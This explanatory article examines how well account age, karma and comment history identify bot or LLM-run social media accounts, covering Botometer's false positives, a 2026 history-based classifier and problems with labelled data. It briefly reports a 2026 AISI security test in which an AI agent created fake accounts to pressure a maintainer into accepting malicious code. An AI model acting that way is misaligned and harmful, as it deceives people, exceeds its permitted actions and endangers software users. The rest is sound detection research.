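# Account age, karma and comment history as signs of an LLM-run social media account

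## The signals people use and how to measure them

Account-history signals are the facts a visitor can check about a social media account apart from its latest post: when it opened, its follower count or reputation score, how much it has posted and what its past comments look like. Moderators, researchers and ordinary users treat these facts as evidence of whether a person or a program runs the account. The practice is older than language models and took shape when many automated accounts did little except post links and advertisements. People now also have to judge accounts whose comments come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write a fluent and relevant reply to almost anything. Much of the debate concerns Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set many of the local rules and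 decide which posts stay up.

### Social bots and LLM-run accounts

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a bot. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) gives the classic one: a computer algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Because that definition includes pretence, it would probably exclude an account that openly posts automatic weather warnings. *Exploring social bots* (2024), a paper on detection methods, doesn't require pretence and counts any account automated enough to produce content or interact with other accounts.

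Researchers differ on how much automation makes an account a bot. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, reserved the term for accounts that software controls "predominantly or completely", whereas Grimme and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, included semi-automatic ones. The literature review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) lists a separate type, the cyborg, which a person operates at some times and software at others. The definition that includes semi-automatic accounts is more useful for judging an account by its history, because a profile page doesn't show how many comments a person reviewed before they were posted. Under this definition, a social bot is an account that software runs wholly or partly, often while posing as a person. An LLM-run account is a social bot whose posts a large language model writes, with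 or without a person's approval.

An account's history still depends on how much a human is involved. In a fully automated account, software picks the threads, writes the comments and posts them without human review. Other operators have the model draft comments and read each one before posting it. They can discard any that would draw downvotes or a ban, so the account's history is likely to be cleaner than if the model had run it alone.

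Some newer accounts are opened by an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) on its own. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. An account that an agent opens for the task at hand is young and nearly empty, so account age, karma and comment history may still work quite well as signals. They work much less well on an account that an operator has run patiently for a year.

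### Age, karma and the comment record

Account age is the time since the account was created. It is easy to check and nobody can speed it up, but it doesn't show whether the same person still controls the account or whether anyone used it in the years since.

Karma is Reddit's reputation score, which rises and falls roughly with the votes that other users give an account's posts and comments. An Android Authority explainer quotes Reddit's help pages as calling karma "only an approximate reflection of your upvotes". According to the explainer, karma comes from posts, comments, awards received and awards given. An account can therefore gain some karma by giving awards, without anyone else approving of its posts or comments.

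The comment record needs more care because a profile can be almost empty for several reasons. A thin history has few posts or comments because the account is new or its owner mostly reads. A hidden history still exists, but the account holder has removed it from the public profile page, which Reddit now allows. In a wiped history, the holder has deleted posts or comments. People do all of these things for ordinary reasons, mainly privacy, and a moderator who treats every blank profile as a thin one will misjudge some of them.

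People rely on these signals mostly because they take time and effort to fake. The platform has had years to ban an old account and hasn't. Karma comes from strangers who read something and liked it, which is a crude form of vetting. A long and varied comment history takes a lot of writing, which people do in the normal course of using the site but a spammer would have to do deliberately, for no immediate return.

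### Why the signals once worked

The best early measurements come from Twitter (now X). *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier, Paxson and Song, 2011) examined 1.8 billion tweets collected over seven months and found 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended. Of the spam accounts Twitter identified, 77% were suspended within a day of their first tweet. With so little time, fewer than 9% formed any social relationship with regular users. Instead, 52% sent unsolicited mentions to strangers and 17% posted in trending topics. According to the slides presented with the paper, the median spam account lasted one day, sent 13 tweets and had two followers.

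Early spam accounts were young because platforms banned them, had few followers because they pestered strangers, and had little history beyond the links they were promoting. All three signs resulted from spamming, so any one of them was a fair clue. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (Ran, Xiao and Xu, 2025) describes similar rules from the early period of bot detection, when researchers looked for short account lifespans and for accounts that followed far more people than followed them.

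Thomas and colleagues estimated that 6% of the accounts still active on Twitter were spammers that the company had missed, which meant that it caught only about 37% of spam accounts. The one-day median lifetime covers only the accounts Twitter caught, and the ones it missed could have been any age. The slides also mention a second style of spamming in 2011, which used long-lived accounts that tweeted a little each day.

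Reddit offers a smaller, similar case. In April 2018 it suspended 944 accounts that it suspected of belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that posted political material under false identities. People may well have written most of the posts, so the accounts are not a sample of social bots, but moderators would have wanted the same signals to expose them. *#TrollTracker* (2018), by DFRLab, a research group that tracks influence operations, counted 662 accounts with zero karma and eight with negative karma. WEIS Radio reported the rest of Reddit's breakdown: 203 accounts had 1 to 999 karma, 58 had 1,000 to 9,999, and 13 had 10,000 or more.

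Those 13 accounts were 1.4% of the list and did much of whatever damage the operation caused. The one with the most karma reached 99,493 points while posing as a Trump supporter. The second, with 48,619, was created in 2010 and kept posting until the day before Reddit published the list. A moderator judging by age and karma would not have flagged it.

*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, an article first published in 2023, describes how bots moved from keyword-driven rules to simple statistical text generators, and then to language models whose replies people find increasingly hard to tell from human conversation. Ran and colleagues warn that bots can now have human-like text and account metadata (the profile details and counts attached to an account), and that detection methods relying on either may work less well.

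However, LLMs weaken the three signals in different ways. A model can fill a comment history directly, but the account earns karma only if readers vote for what the model writes. The model cannot change the account's creation date, but it weakens age as a signal indirectly. Moderators have less reason to ban an account that posts plausible comments, so the account lasts longer.

### Gates and diagnoses

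People use the same signal as a gate or to make a diagnosis, and a good deal of confused argument comes from mixing up the two. A gate is a threshold that an account must pass before it may do something. For example, many subreddits require a minimum account age or karma score for posting, on top of whatever site-wide filters Reddit runs. A diagnosis is a judgement that a particular account is a bot.

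A requirement such as a minimum account age works by making abuse more expensive, so it doesn't depend on judging any account correctly. PPC Land reports that a Reddit moderator proposed requiring accounts to be a year old before they can hide their posting history. The moderator did not claim that younger accounts are bots, and gave an economic reason for the rule: "Increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms."

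A minimum account age hinders spammers more when their accounts are banned quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subreddit requires accounts to be 30 days old and that its moderators ban a spam account on the day it first posts. A spammer who wants to post daily then has to keep about 30 accounts waiting at any time. If each account's posts are good enough to avoid a ban for six months, the spammer needs a replacement only twice a year and the 30-day wait hardly matters. Moderators could therefore make the same age limit more effective by finding abusive accounts sooner.

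Age and karma thresholds also burden honest users. In August 2026 Reddit announced that it planned to rely less on age and karma in deciding who may post where, and Stuff (2026) quotes the company describing such thresholds as "invisible barriers" for new users. Social Media Today reports that Reddit also acknowledged the filters are there to protect communities. Reddit plans to let moderators apply their subreddit's rules through an AI tool that examines each post. Judging whether this is an improvement requires measuring how much abuse gets in, how much that abuse costs to mount, and how many legitimate users give up trying to post.

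Identifying an account as a bot requires much stronger evidence than setting a minimum age or karma for posting. A newcomer who doesn't meet the minimum waits a few weeks or asks a moderator for an exception, but someone wrongly identified as a bot faces an accusation they may have no good way to disprove, and perhaps a ban.

A signal that works poorly as a barrier may still be useful evidence about an account, and vice versa. A minimum karma of ten may be useless for judging whether an account with 5,000 points is a bot, but still keep out the laziest spam. A one-day age limit might deter almost nobody, even if a large share of the accounts that run into it turn out to be spammers.

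### Measuring a diagnosis

In a hypothetical community of 1,000 accounts, 50 are bots and 950 are humans, so the prevalence of bots, also called the base rate, is 5%. A moderator flags any account that is under three months old and has almost no comments. This rule flags 80% of the bots and 10% of the humans.

The rule's recall, the share of bots that it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of human accounts that it wrongly flags, is 10%. It flags 135 accounts in all, 40 bots and 95 humans, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, is about 30%. Most people would expect a flagged account to be a bot if they heard only the first two figures. Precision is the figure that matters to someone about to make an accusation, because more than two in three accusations based on this rule would be false.

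The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a signal is among bots than among humans. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, which is 8. Using it is the quickest way to get from the base rate to the precision. The odds that a random account is a bot are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, which is the same 30%. A ratio of 8 is respectable evidence, but bots are so rare that most flagged accounts are still human.

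Now suppose that LLM-run accounts with months of ordinary comments replace most of the old bots, and recall falls to 20%. The rule still flags 95 humans, whose accounts have not changed, but only 10 bots. About 10% of the 105 flagged accounts are then bots, and the likelihood ratio is 2. If recall fell to 10%, the signal would be equally common among bots and humans, the ratio would be 1, and a flagged account would be no more likely to be a bot than one drawn at random.

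| Recall | Bots flagged (of 50) | Humans flagged (of 950) | Precision | Likelihood ratio | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 8 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 10 | 95 | 10% | 2 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 5 | 95 | 5% | 1 | 0.50 |

As the rule catches fewer bots, moderators who keep using it still wrongly accuse the same 95 people. Passing the check also becomes weaker evidence that an account is human. At 80% recall, 10 of the 865 unflagged accounts are bots, about 1%, so a long, full history counts in an account's favour. At 20% recall, 40 of the 895 unflagged accounts are bots, or 4.5%, barely below the 5% that the moderator would have assumed without checking.

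ROC-AUC, the last column, is the measure that research papers report most readily. It applies to a classifier, a program that scores each account on how bot-like it seems. It is the chance that a random bot scores above a random human, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ran and colleagues recommend it for data in which bots are rare, because plain accuracy is misleading there. In the invented community, the original rule classifies about 89.5% of accounts correctly, while a rule that never flags anyone classifies about 95% correctly. ROC-AUC avoids this problem because it does not depend on how common bots are, but for the same reason it does not show what share of flagged accounts belong to humans. The original rule has a ROC-AUC of 0.85, which would look decent in an abstract even though the rule's precision is only 30%.

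A high share of bots in the test sample can also make a rule's precision misleadingly high. If the moderator had tested the original rule on 500 bots and 500 humans, it would have flagged 400 bots and 50 humans, for a precision of 89%. A balanced sample like this is convenient for training a classifier, but the precision measured on it does not carry over to a subreddit where one account in twenty is a bot.

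Account age, karma and history length provide less evidence together than independent signals would, because an account a week old has had little time to write comments or collect votes. The naïve Bayes method, which Ran and colleagues apply to patterns of who follows whom, assumes that signals are independent once one knows whether the account is a bot, so their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. Under that assumption, two signals with a ratio of 8 each would raise the invented community's odds from 1:19 to 64:19, a probability of 77%. If instead every young account in the community had low karma, and every low-karma account were young, the karma score would add nothing and the probability would stay at 30%.

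These measures can't be evaluated without ground truth, which is knowledge of who runs an account that doesn't come from the signals being tested. Ground truth is usually incomplete, as Reddit's list of 944 suspended accounts shows. A rule that flagged every account with zero or negative karma would have caught 670 of them, a recall of 71%. But the list contains no ordinary users, so it can't be used to calculate the rule's false positive rate, precision or likelihood ratio. The labels are also open to some doubt, since Global Voices (2018) found a user protesting that three of the accounts were theirs and that they "just happen to be from Russia".

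*Karma Chameleons* (Floam, 2025), a thesis on detecting Reddit bots, describes collecting accounts clearly known to be run by humans or bots as one of the main difficulties of the field, and adds that research on Reddit is scarce compared with Twitter. If researchers label accounts as bots because they look new and empty, then test whether those same traits predict the label, the traits will seem to predict it very well because they were used to assign it. Suspension by the platform is a better label, but it is still partly circular if the platform's staff or software considered account age when deciding whom to suspend.

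## Botometer tested on accounts whose owners were known

For several years, social scientists trying to detect Twitter bots mostly used Botometer, a program built at Indiana University and first released as BotOrNot. Its makers trained it on spammers, purchased followers and automated feeds from the years before language models could write convincing posts. It stopped collecting data from Twitter in 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Two teams tested it on accounts whose operators they already knew or could work out by hand. Their samples included human users, unlike Reddit's list of suspended accounts, so the teams could count how many humans Botometer wrongly classified as bots.

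### What Botometer scored

*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial by three of Botometer's makers, explains how the program worked. It converted an account's profile, its 200 most recent tweets and tweets that mentioned it into more than 1,000 numerical features, including account age, the length of the screen name, the timing of posts and the number of verbs in the tweets. A random forest, a large collection of decision rules learned from labelled examples, then compared the account with known bots and humans. The more rules matched it with the bots, the closer its score came to 1.

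A score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot, so version 3 added an estimate of that chance, the complete automation probability, which combined the score with an assumed bot prevalence of 15%. In the tutorial's example, 90% of accounts with a raw score of 0.96 or more are bots. Yang and colleagues call the remaining 10% a false positive rate, but the 90% is the precision, so the 10% is the false discovery rate.

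Most researchers wanted a yes or no for each account, so they chose a threshold and counted every account that scored above it as a bot. Pew Research Center used Botometer to study about 140,000 accounts because the tool had worked in earlier research and in Pew's own tests. With a threshold of 0.43, Pew estimated that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Keller and Klinger, two political communication researchers, used 0.76 and concluded that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were social bots. By May 2022, a Google Scholar search for the tool's two names returned 1,720 results. According to Yang and colleagues, Botometer was then handling about 250,000 queries a day.

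### Daily scores for 4,134 accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer version 3 on accounts that a person could easily classify. They reasoned that if the tool could not tell these apart, it would do worse on ordinary Twitter data. The human accounts included 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots included 27 that tweeted in German and 928 others, most of them self-declared bots from Botwiki, a directory of creative bots. They added 2,161 accounts, including 699 bots, that Botometer's makers had labelled and used to train it. A script requested a score for every account each midnight from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

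Botometer's ROC-AUC over the whole collection was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 its makers reported in 2017. The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a baseline model in the makers' paper also scored 0.85. The results for separate groups are more informative. The last column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, calculated after Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. Random guessing would score 0.15.

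| Accounts compared | ROC-AUC | Area under precision-recall curve, 15% bots |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| US politicians and the 928 bots | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| German politicians and the 928 bots | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| German politicians and the 27 German bots | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| The makers' own labelled accounts | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The second and third rows contain the same bots, so the difference between them comes from the human accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser attribute it to language, but that can't easily explain all of it, because these scores exclude the features that depend on English. The American figure may also overstate Botometer's accuracy. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that Botometer misclassified 47% of Congress members in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect the makers added those accounts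 to the training data in between.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser applied Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76 to the resampled accounts to see what a study would get in practice. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2, which implies a false positive rate of about 2.5% and a likelihood ratio of about 8. When the only humans were German politicians, precision fell to 0.24, recall to 0.1 and the likelihood ratio to about 1.8, so a flag raised the probability that an account was a bot from 15% to only 24%. Using the complete automation probability instead, with another study's threshold of 0.25, gave a precision of 0.55 overall and 0.30 when the only humans were German politicians.

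### Humans who barely posted

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser manually checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged as bots at the 0.76 threshold. One had linked her Facebook page to Twitter so that her Facebook posts also appeared there, and Botometer might have detected that as automation. Most of the others were largely inactive and had not tweeted during the period.

Gallwitz and Kreil found the same pattern on a larger scale in May 2019, when they repeated Keller and Klinger's study of German party followers and examined 109 of the accounts that Botometer rated as bots. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in July 2017 and never got an answer. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once. Whenever Gallwitz and Kreil opened a new account and posted a single tweet, Botometer gave it a score close to the maximum. Long inactivity seemed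 to be another main cause of high scores, and the Botometer website later warned users that scores for inactive accounts might be inaccurate.

Yang and colleagues accept that inactive accounts cause errors and attribute them to a lack of data. But missing data would better explain a score near the middle of the scale than one near the top. The high scores may come partly from the training set, which included more than a thousand purchased fake followers. An account that exists only to follow others has no need to tweet, so a classifier trained on such accounts could easily learn to treat a nearly empty record as a sign of a bot.

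A second study that Gallwitz and Kreil re-examined gives some idea of how much inactive accounts contributed to the share Botometer flagged. It covered about five million accounts that had tweeted about vaccines, which excluded nearly everyone who never posted. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 3.8% of them, compared with 67% of the German party followers. The two populations differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of inactivity.

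The equivalent on Reddit is someone who has read the site for years but rarely comments. A moderator who treats a short comment history as suspicious makes the same mistake as Botometer, usually with far less information.

### Scores that changed from day to day

The scores were also unstable over the three months of daily readings. Of the 928 bots, 27.2% scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on at least one other. The share was 7.4% for German politicians and 0.6% for American ones. Each account had about ninety readings, so even small fluctuations will push an account near the threshold across it at some point. These figures therefore overstate how often two studies would disagree about an account. Even so, a list of bots based on a single day's scores is hard to reproduce.

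An account's Botometer score could change over time because the tool used only the latest 200 tweets and recent mentions. Yang and colleagues plot the changing scores of one account that posted about 16 tweets a week, a rate that replaces all 200 tweets in about three months. Scores for very active accounts change faster. The tutorial therefore advises researchers to score accounts right after collecting their tweets.

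### The makers' reply

Botometer's makers answered that some of the German politicians might have used some automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser replied that their manual check had found one possible case in 27.

CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), the university research centre's announcement of a newer version, says that bots keep changing and that the model needs retraining from time to time. Version 4 uses a separate classifier for each kind of bot, such as spammers or fake followers, on the theory that humans behave alike while bots differ from one another. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 when trained on part of the labelled data and tested on the rest, so that figure measures how well the model recognises accounts like those it was trained on.

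Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that version 4 performed better and addressed some of their criticism. But they said it was still unclear what kind of bot the tool detected, that its training data for other languages was inadequate, and that scores could still drift. Their own set of accounts can't resolve these questions, because Botometer's makers added it to version 4's training data.

Yang and colleagues, who make Botometer, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser both advise researchers to label a sample of the accounts they are studying by hand before trusting a threshold. Yang and colleagues compared tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple shares. Likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets at a threshold of 0.5, but a larger share of the Apple tweets at 0.7. Yang and colleagues prefer to compare whole distributions of scores between groups. Rauchfleisch and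 Kaiser advise against that too, because groups with identical shares of bots produced differently shaped distributions.

### Gallwitz and Kreil's harsher conclusion

Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that studies based on Botometer had "just investigated false positives and artifacts". They repeated a German study of party followers 20 months later with the same threshold, and Botometer flagged 51.8% as bots, five times the original figure. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts, every 2,500th on the ranked list, and found no bots. They also took every 1,500th flagged account from a vaccine study and could examine 121. Of these, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors and researchers who used their real names. The other five were harmless, such as a feed of Dutch job openings.

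They also argue that counting flagged accounts is circular. An optimal classifier calls an account a bot only when its features are sufficiently more common among bots than among humans, and what counts as sufficient depends on how rare bots are:

p(features | bot) / p(features | human) > (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

The ratio has to exceed 1 if half of all accounts are bots, and about 5.7 if 15% are. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to assuming what share of accounts are bots, which is what these studies set out to measure.

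The argument rules out the usual method of counting, but not every estimate. A researcher who knows the tool's recall and false positive rate in a given population can correct the count by subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share and dividing by recall minus the false positive rate. But the error rates change with the population, as the results for German and American politicians showed, so someone has to check accounts by hand each time.

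Gallwitz and Kreil say they never found a social bot, but a sample of 109 with no bots is still compatible with nearly 3% of the flagged accounts being bots, or about 7,000 of the 270,572. They also did not examine accounts that Botometer had rated as human, and a manual check for traces of automation will miss a bot that leaves none. Yang and colleagues accuse some unnamed critics of picking small groups with high error rates to discredit the whole field. That complaint could apply to Gallwitz and Kreil's tests on Nobel laureates and news agency staff, but not to the two samples they drew at fixed intervals from complete lists, which are their strongest evidence.

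### Bots that announced themselves

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser chose obvious bots, which made their ground truth reliable but limits what the recall figure can show. Botwiki's bots are mostly open projects, many with published code, and a person reading their profiles would have identified them at once. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expect bots that pose as people to be harder to catch, which is plausible, but they had no such group to test. They also didn't measure any signal separately. Account age was one of more than a thousand features, so a poor overall score doesn't show whether age helped detect bots in 2019.

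Researchers studying Reddit also have few hidden bots whose operators are known. In *Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level*, Matyjaszek (2026) searched for phrases such as "I'm a bot" and for usernames containing "bot", checked each account by hand, and identified 411 bots among 1,418 accounts. Matyjaszek describes the targets as overt, non-malicious bots, and the classifiers work well on them. However, such a search would rarely find an LLM-run account posing as a person.

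### Botometer after 2023

In March 2023 Twitter began charging for the data access on which Botometer depended. An opinion piece in The Hill put the new price at up to $42,000 a month for access that had been free or nearly free. *Botometer X Python API*, documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, says that since June 2024 the service has returned scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. These scores come from BotometerLite, a simpler model that uses only profile information. Users can still get new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to the university's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*. Otherwise, a researcher who looks up an X account today will get a score based on data more than three years old, or no score if the account is newer than the data.

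In October 2026 the makers brought the method to Bluesky, a rival network that still lets outsiders collect data. The Observatory on Social Media's *New OSoMe tools* (2026) reports that Botometer Blue rates profiles with a model similar to the one it once used on Twitter. It also gives each account a "slop score", which estimates how closely the account's recent posts resemble text from AI-powered social bots. The makers say their new text models outperformed earlier ones on real-world data, but the announcement gives no false positive rate for either score.

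## A 2026 classifier that uses only account history

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested the history signals on their own, which the Botometer tests did not do. It makes the strongest recent case for relying on them.

Katyal, an independent researcher, compares how hard it is for a bot operator to fake different kinds of evidence. A language model can easily rewrite every post, but nobody can change the creation date Twitter recorded for an account. Followers, posts and places on other users' lists also build up slowly. A detector that gives most weight to history therefore leaves operators with only the harder attacks. Katyal recommends that platforms use history as the main signal and text as a supporting one.

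### The experiment

Katyal used 2,432 Twitter accounts from a collection that circulates on the code-sharing site GitHub. People had reviewed the profiles and labelled 1,387 of the accounts human and 1,045 bots. From each profile Katyal calculated 24 features:

- five built on account age, such as posts per day;
- five on followers and accounts followed;
- six on whether the holder had filled in the profile and had a verified badge;
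- seven on the spelling of the handle and display name;
- one comparing posts with likes.

Twelve text features counted things like words, links and hashtags in the biography and in a single post.

Katyal trained a random forest on four-fifths of the accounts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every account had been tested. The classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.977 with the history features, 0.830 with the text features and 0.981 with both. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, put the three in the same order. Katyal calls 0.977 and 0.981 statistically indistinguishable, but Katyal's own test on a separate 30% of the accounts did detect a difference (p = 0.008). The difference is too small to matter in practice.

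Katyal then used a script to simulate an operator who rewrites bots' posts with a language model. The script gave the posts about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts and removed long runs of capitals and repeated exclamation marks. Because a real model would also change the wording, Katyal ran a harsher version that replaced the bots' text measurements with values drawn from the human accounts. The table gives the ROC-AUC on the 730 test accounts.

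| Features | Original posts | Every bot post edited | Text measurements replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Text | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

With 730 accounts, guessing would fairly often produce a score as low as 0.466, which Katyal describes as well below chance. A text classifier should do about as well as guessing when the bots' measurements come from humans.

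### Why the history score did not move

None of the history features depends on what a post says, so the history classifier would have scored 0.981 whatever the script did to the text. Its robustness depends on the assumption that an operator can't alter an account's history, which the experiment doesn't test.

The assumption holds for the creation date but is weaker for much of the rest. Katyal describes an attacker with full control over profile fields, and about half of the 24 features cover the name or whether the profile is complete. Removing either of these groups lowered the ROC-AUC by only about 0.001, compared with 0.010 for the age group. However, four of the five most important features after account age depend on the account's number of follows, likes, posts or followers, and the holder controls most of those.

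The simulation also kept the account ages and follower counts the bots had reached while posting cruder text, although better writing might have changed both. Measuring that effect would require tracking real LLM-run accounts over time.

Katyal concedes that sleeper bots, which build up ordinary-looking activity for a long time before anyone uses them, "will defeat account-age features". So will old accounts that an operator buys, and a stolen account comes with a real person's history. Katyal suggests looking for a sudden change in behaviour, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. This seems promising for stolen and bought accounts, but Katyal didn't test it, and it would miss an account that one model had run in the same style from the start.

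The comparison also puts text at a disadvantage, because it uses only twelve counts taken from a biography and one post. A moderator reading through somebody's comments sees much more. The score of 0.830 shows the limits of those counts, but we can infer little from it about how much evidence a full comment record contains.

### Famous humans and four-year-old bots

The accounts date from 2017–18, before Twitter sold verification and before operators had models like GPT-4. They probably go back to a spring 2017 competition for a machine-learning class at New York University. *Profils d'utilisateurs Twitter* (2021), a dataset on the French government's open-data site, merges data from that competition with other sources.

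The human accounts in the collection are unusual. Some 46% had a verified badge, which Twitter at the time gave mainly to public figures and organisations, compared with 1% of the bots. Katyal reports follower counts on a logarithmic scale, and the averages convert to roughly 9,800 for humans and 175 for bots. A classifier can do very well on such a sample by separating prominent accounts from obscure ones. Dropping the badge wouldn't fix this, since follower counts carry much of the same information. Katyal warns that paid verification has weakened the badge as a signal, but had no current labelled accounts with which to measure the effect.

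Katyal counted every account's age to 1 January 2018, when the average bot account was 1,429 days old, or nearly four years, and the average human account was 2,420 days old. Age was the classifier's most important feature, yet an average bot from this collection would pass any minimum-age rule that a subreddit is likely to set. The classifier used the fact that bot accounts were younger than those of well-known people, whereas moderators mostly look for accounts opened very recently.

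Katyal also scored 100 accounts from *TwiBot-20* (2021), a larger dataset for training bot detectors, and 16 scored as more likely bot than human. The public sample doesn't label accounts as bot or human, so Katyal could only examine the highest and lowest scores. Basketball player Shaquille O'Neal's account, with 15.3 million followers, was among the lowest. The highest scores went to accounts with almost no followers or posts, an unfilled profile and a handle made of a name and digits. Katyal finds this plausible, but Twitter itself generated such handles for new users, and the description would also fit people who signed up, looked around and left, the kind of people Botometer repeatedly flagged.

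### What a flag would mean outside the test

On the 730 test accounts the history classifier flagged 277 of 314 bots and 14 of 416 humans. Its recall was therefore 88% and its false positive rate 3.4%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 26. Botometer's was about 8 at the threshold that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser examined. If both rates carried over unchanged to a population of 10,000 accounts, the results would depend on how common bots were:

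| Prevalence | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (as in Katyal's data) | 3,793 | 192 | 95% |
| 15% | 1,323 | 286 | 82% |
| 5% | 441 | 320 | 58% |
| 1% | 88 | 333 | 21% |

Nobody outside a platform knows which row applies. Walsh writes in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems* that in 2022 Twitter estimated that 5% of its monetizable daily users were automated accounts, while Elon Musk, who was then buying the company, said the share was far higher. If Twitter's figure was right, about four in ten flagged accounts would belong to people.

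The false positive rate is based on only 14 misclassified humans, so it is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0% to 5.6%, which puts precision between 45% and 70% at 5% prevalence. The rate may also be higher among quiet users. When Katyal divided the test accounts by number of posts, the ROC-AUC was 0.957 in the least active quartile and 0.996 in the third. Katyal doesn't give a separate false positive rate for the least active accounts, which a moderator would want before judging someone with little history. Katyal advises using a classifier's output to inform human review, not as grounds for automatic enforcement.

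### Labels that come from the profile

All of these figures depend on the labels being correct. Reviewers labelled Katyal's accounts by looking at their profiles, so they saw much of the information the classifier later used. If a reviewer mistook a quiet newcomer for a bot, the classifier would probably make the same mistake, and it would count as a correct prediction.

A few such errors would change the results considerably. If 20 of the 277 bots that the classifier caught were really people with dormant accounts, its true false positive rate would be 7.8%, more than double the reported rate, and precision at 5% prevalence would fall from 58% to 37%. Errors in the other direction also go undetected. If a bot passes for a person, the reviewer labels it human, and the classifier's failure to catch it counts as correct. The 88% recall therefore applies only to bots that a reviewer could recognise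 from a profile in 2017.

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), a review, notes that ground truth is usually lacking and that people assign labels after looking at the data. For *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), four volunteers helped to label 3,000 Twitter accounts from their public profiles. They had examples to go by but no precise instructions, and the researchers treated a stock profile image as an obvious flag. The researchers also discarded the accounts that annotators couldn't decide on, which removed the hard cases and made any later test easier.

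Annotators for *TwiBot-20* had to read a guide to five characteristics of bots before they started. The researchers kept a crowd label only if at least four of five annotators agreed, and they acknowledge that annotation depends heavily on the annotators' assumptions.

*TwiBot-22* (2022) has the most circular labels. Five experts judged each of 1,000 accounts, and software labeled the rest of the nearly one million in the dataset. Eight hand-written rules and seven detection models produced provisional labels, which the researchers combined and used to train a final classifier. One of the rules used verified status, and some of the models used creation time, follower count and name length. Testing account age on this dataset therefore partly tests whether age agrees with labels it helped to assign. Katyal names the full versions of these two datasets as the obvious next test for the history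 classifier. A good result would show that the classifier transfers to other collections, but the labels would still depend partly on the same signals.

Automatic labelling can also miss bots. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) describes *MISBOT*, a dataset that relies on a labelling program about as accurate as crowd workers, and warns that the program may have missed several bots.

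### The word "earthquake"

High accuracy on a single labelled dataset is easier to get than it sounds. Walsh writes that a group at MIT wanted to study harmful information and needed to remove the bots first. They downloaded a standard dataset, ran an off-the-shelf model and immediately got 99% accuracy. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," said Zachary Schutzman, a member of the group.

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examines eleven datasets that researchers commonly use to test bot detectors. The team trained small decision trees on each dataset, allowing at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. On most of the datasets, these trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy, which other researchers had often reached with neural networks or hundreds of features.

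In a widely used 2017 dataset, a rule that labelled an account human if it had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", and a bot otherwise, was 98% accurate. Calling every account a bot would have been about 76% accurate. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a reply from researchers in the field, later clarified that the human accounts came from an earlier project on using social media to detect natural disasters. An automated account had asked people who tweeted about an earthquake for details, and their answers showed that they were human. The labels were therefore probably sound, but they were tied to a topic unrelated to whether an account is human.

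Creation date was one of the main clues in a 2011 dataset, where a decision tree with two questions reached 91% accuracy. The spammers in the dataset were accounts that had approached decoy Twitter accounts over about eight months from December 2009. Very few of them had been opened more than a month before the collection began, presumably because Twitter was suspending spammers quickly. Spam accounts did tend to be new at the time, as the one-day median lifetime of suspended accounts also suggests. But the tree splits on a fixed date rather than on account age, and a cut-off in late 2009 would classify nearly every account opened since as a bot.

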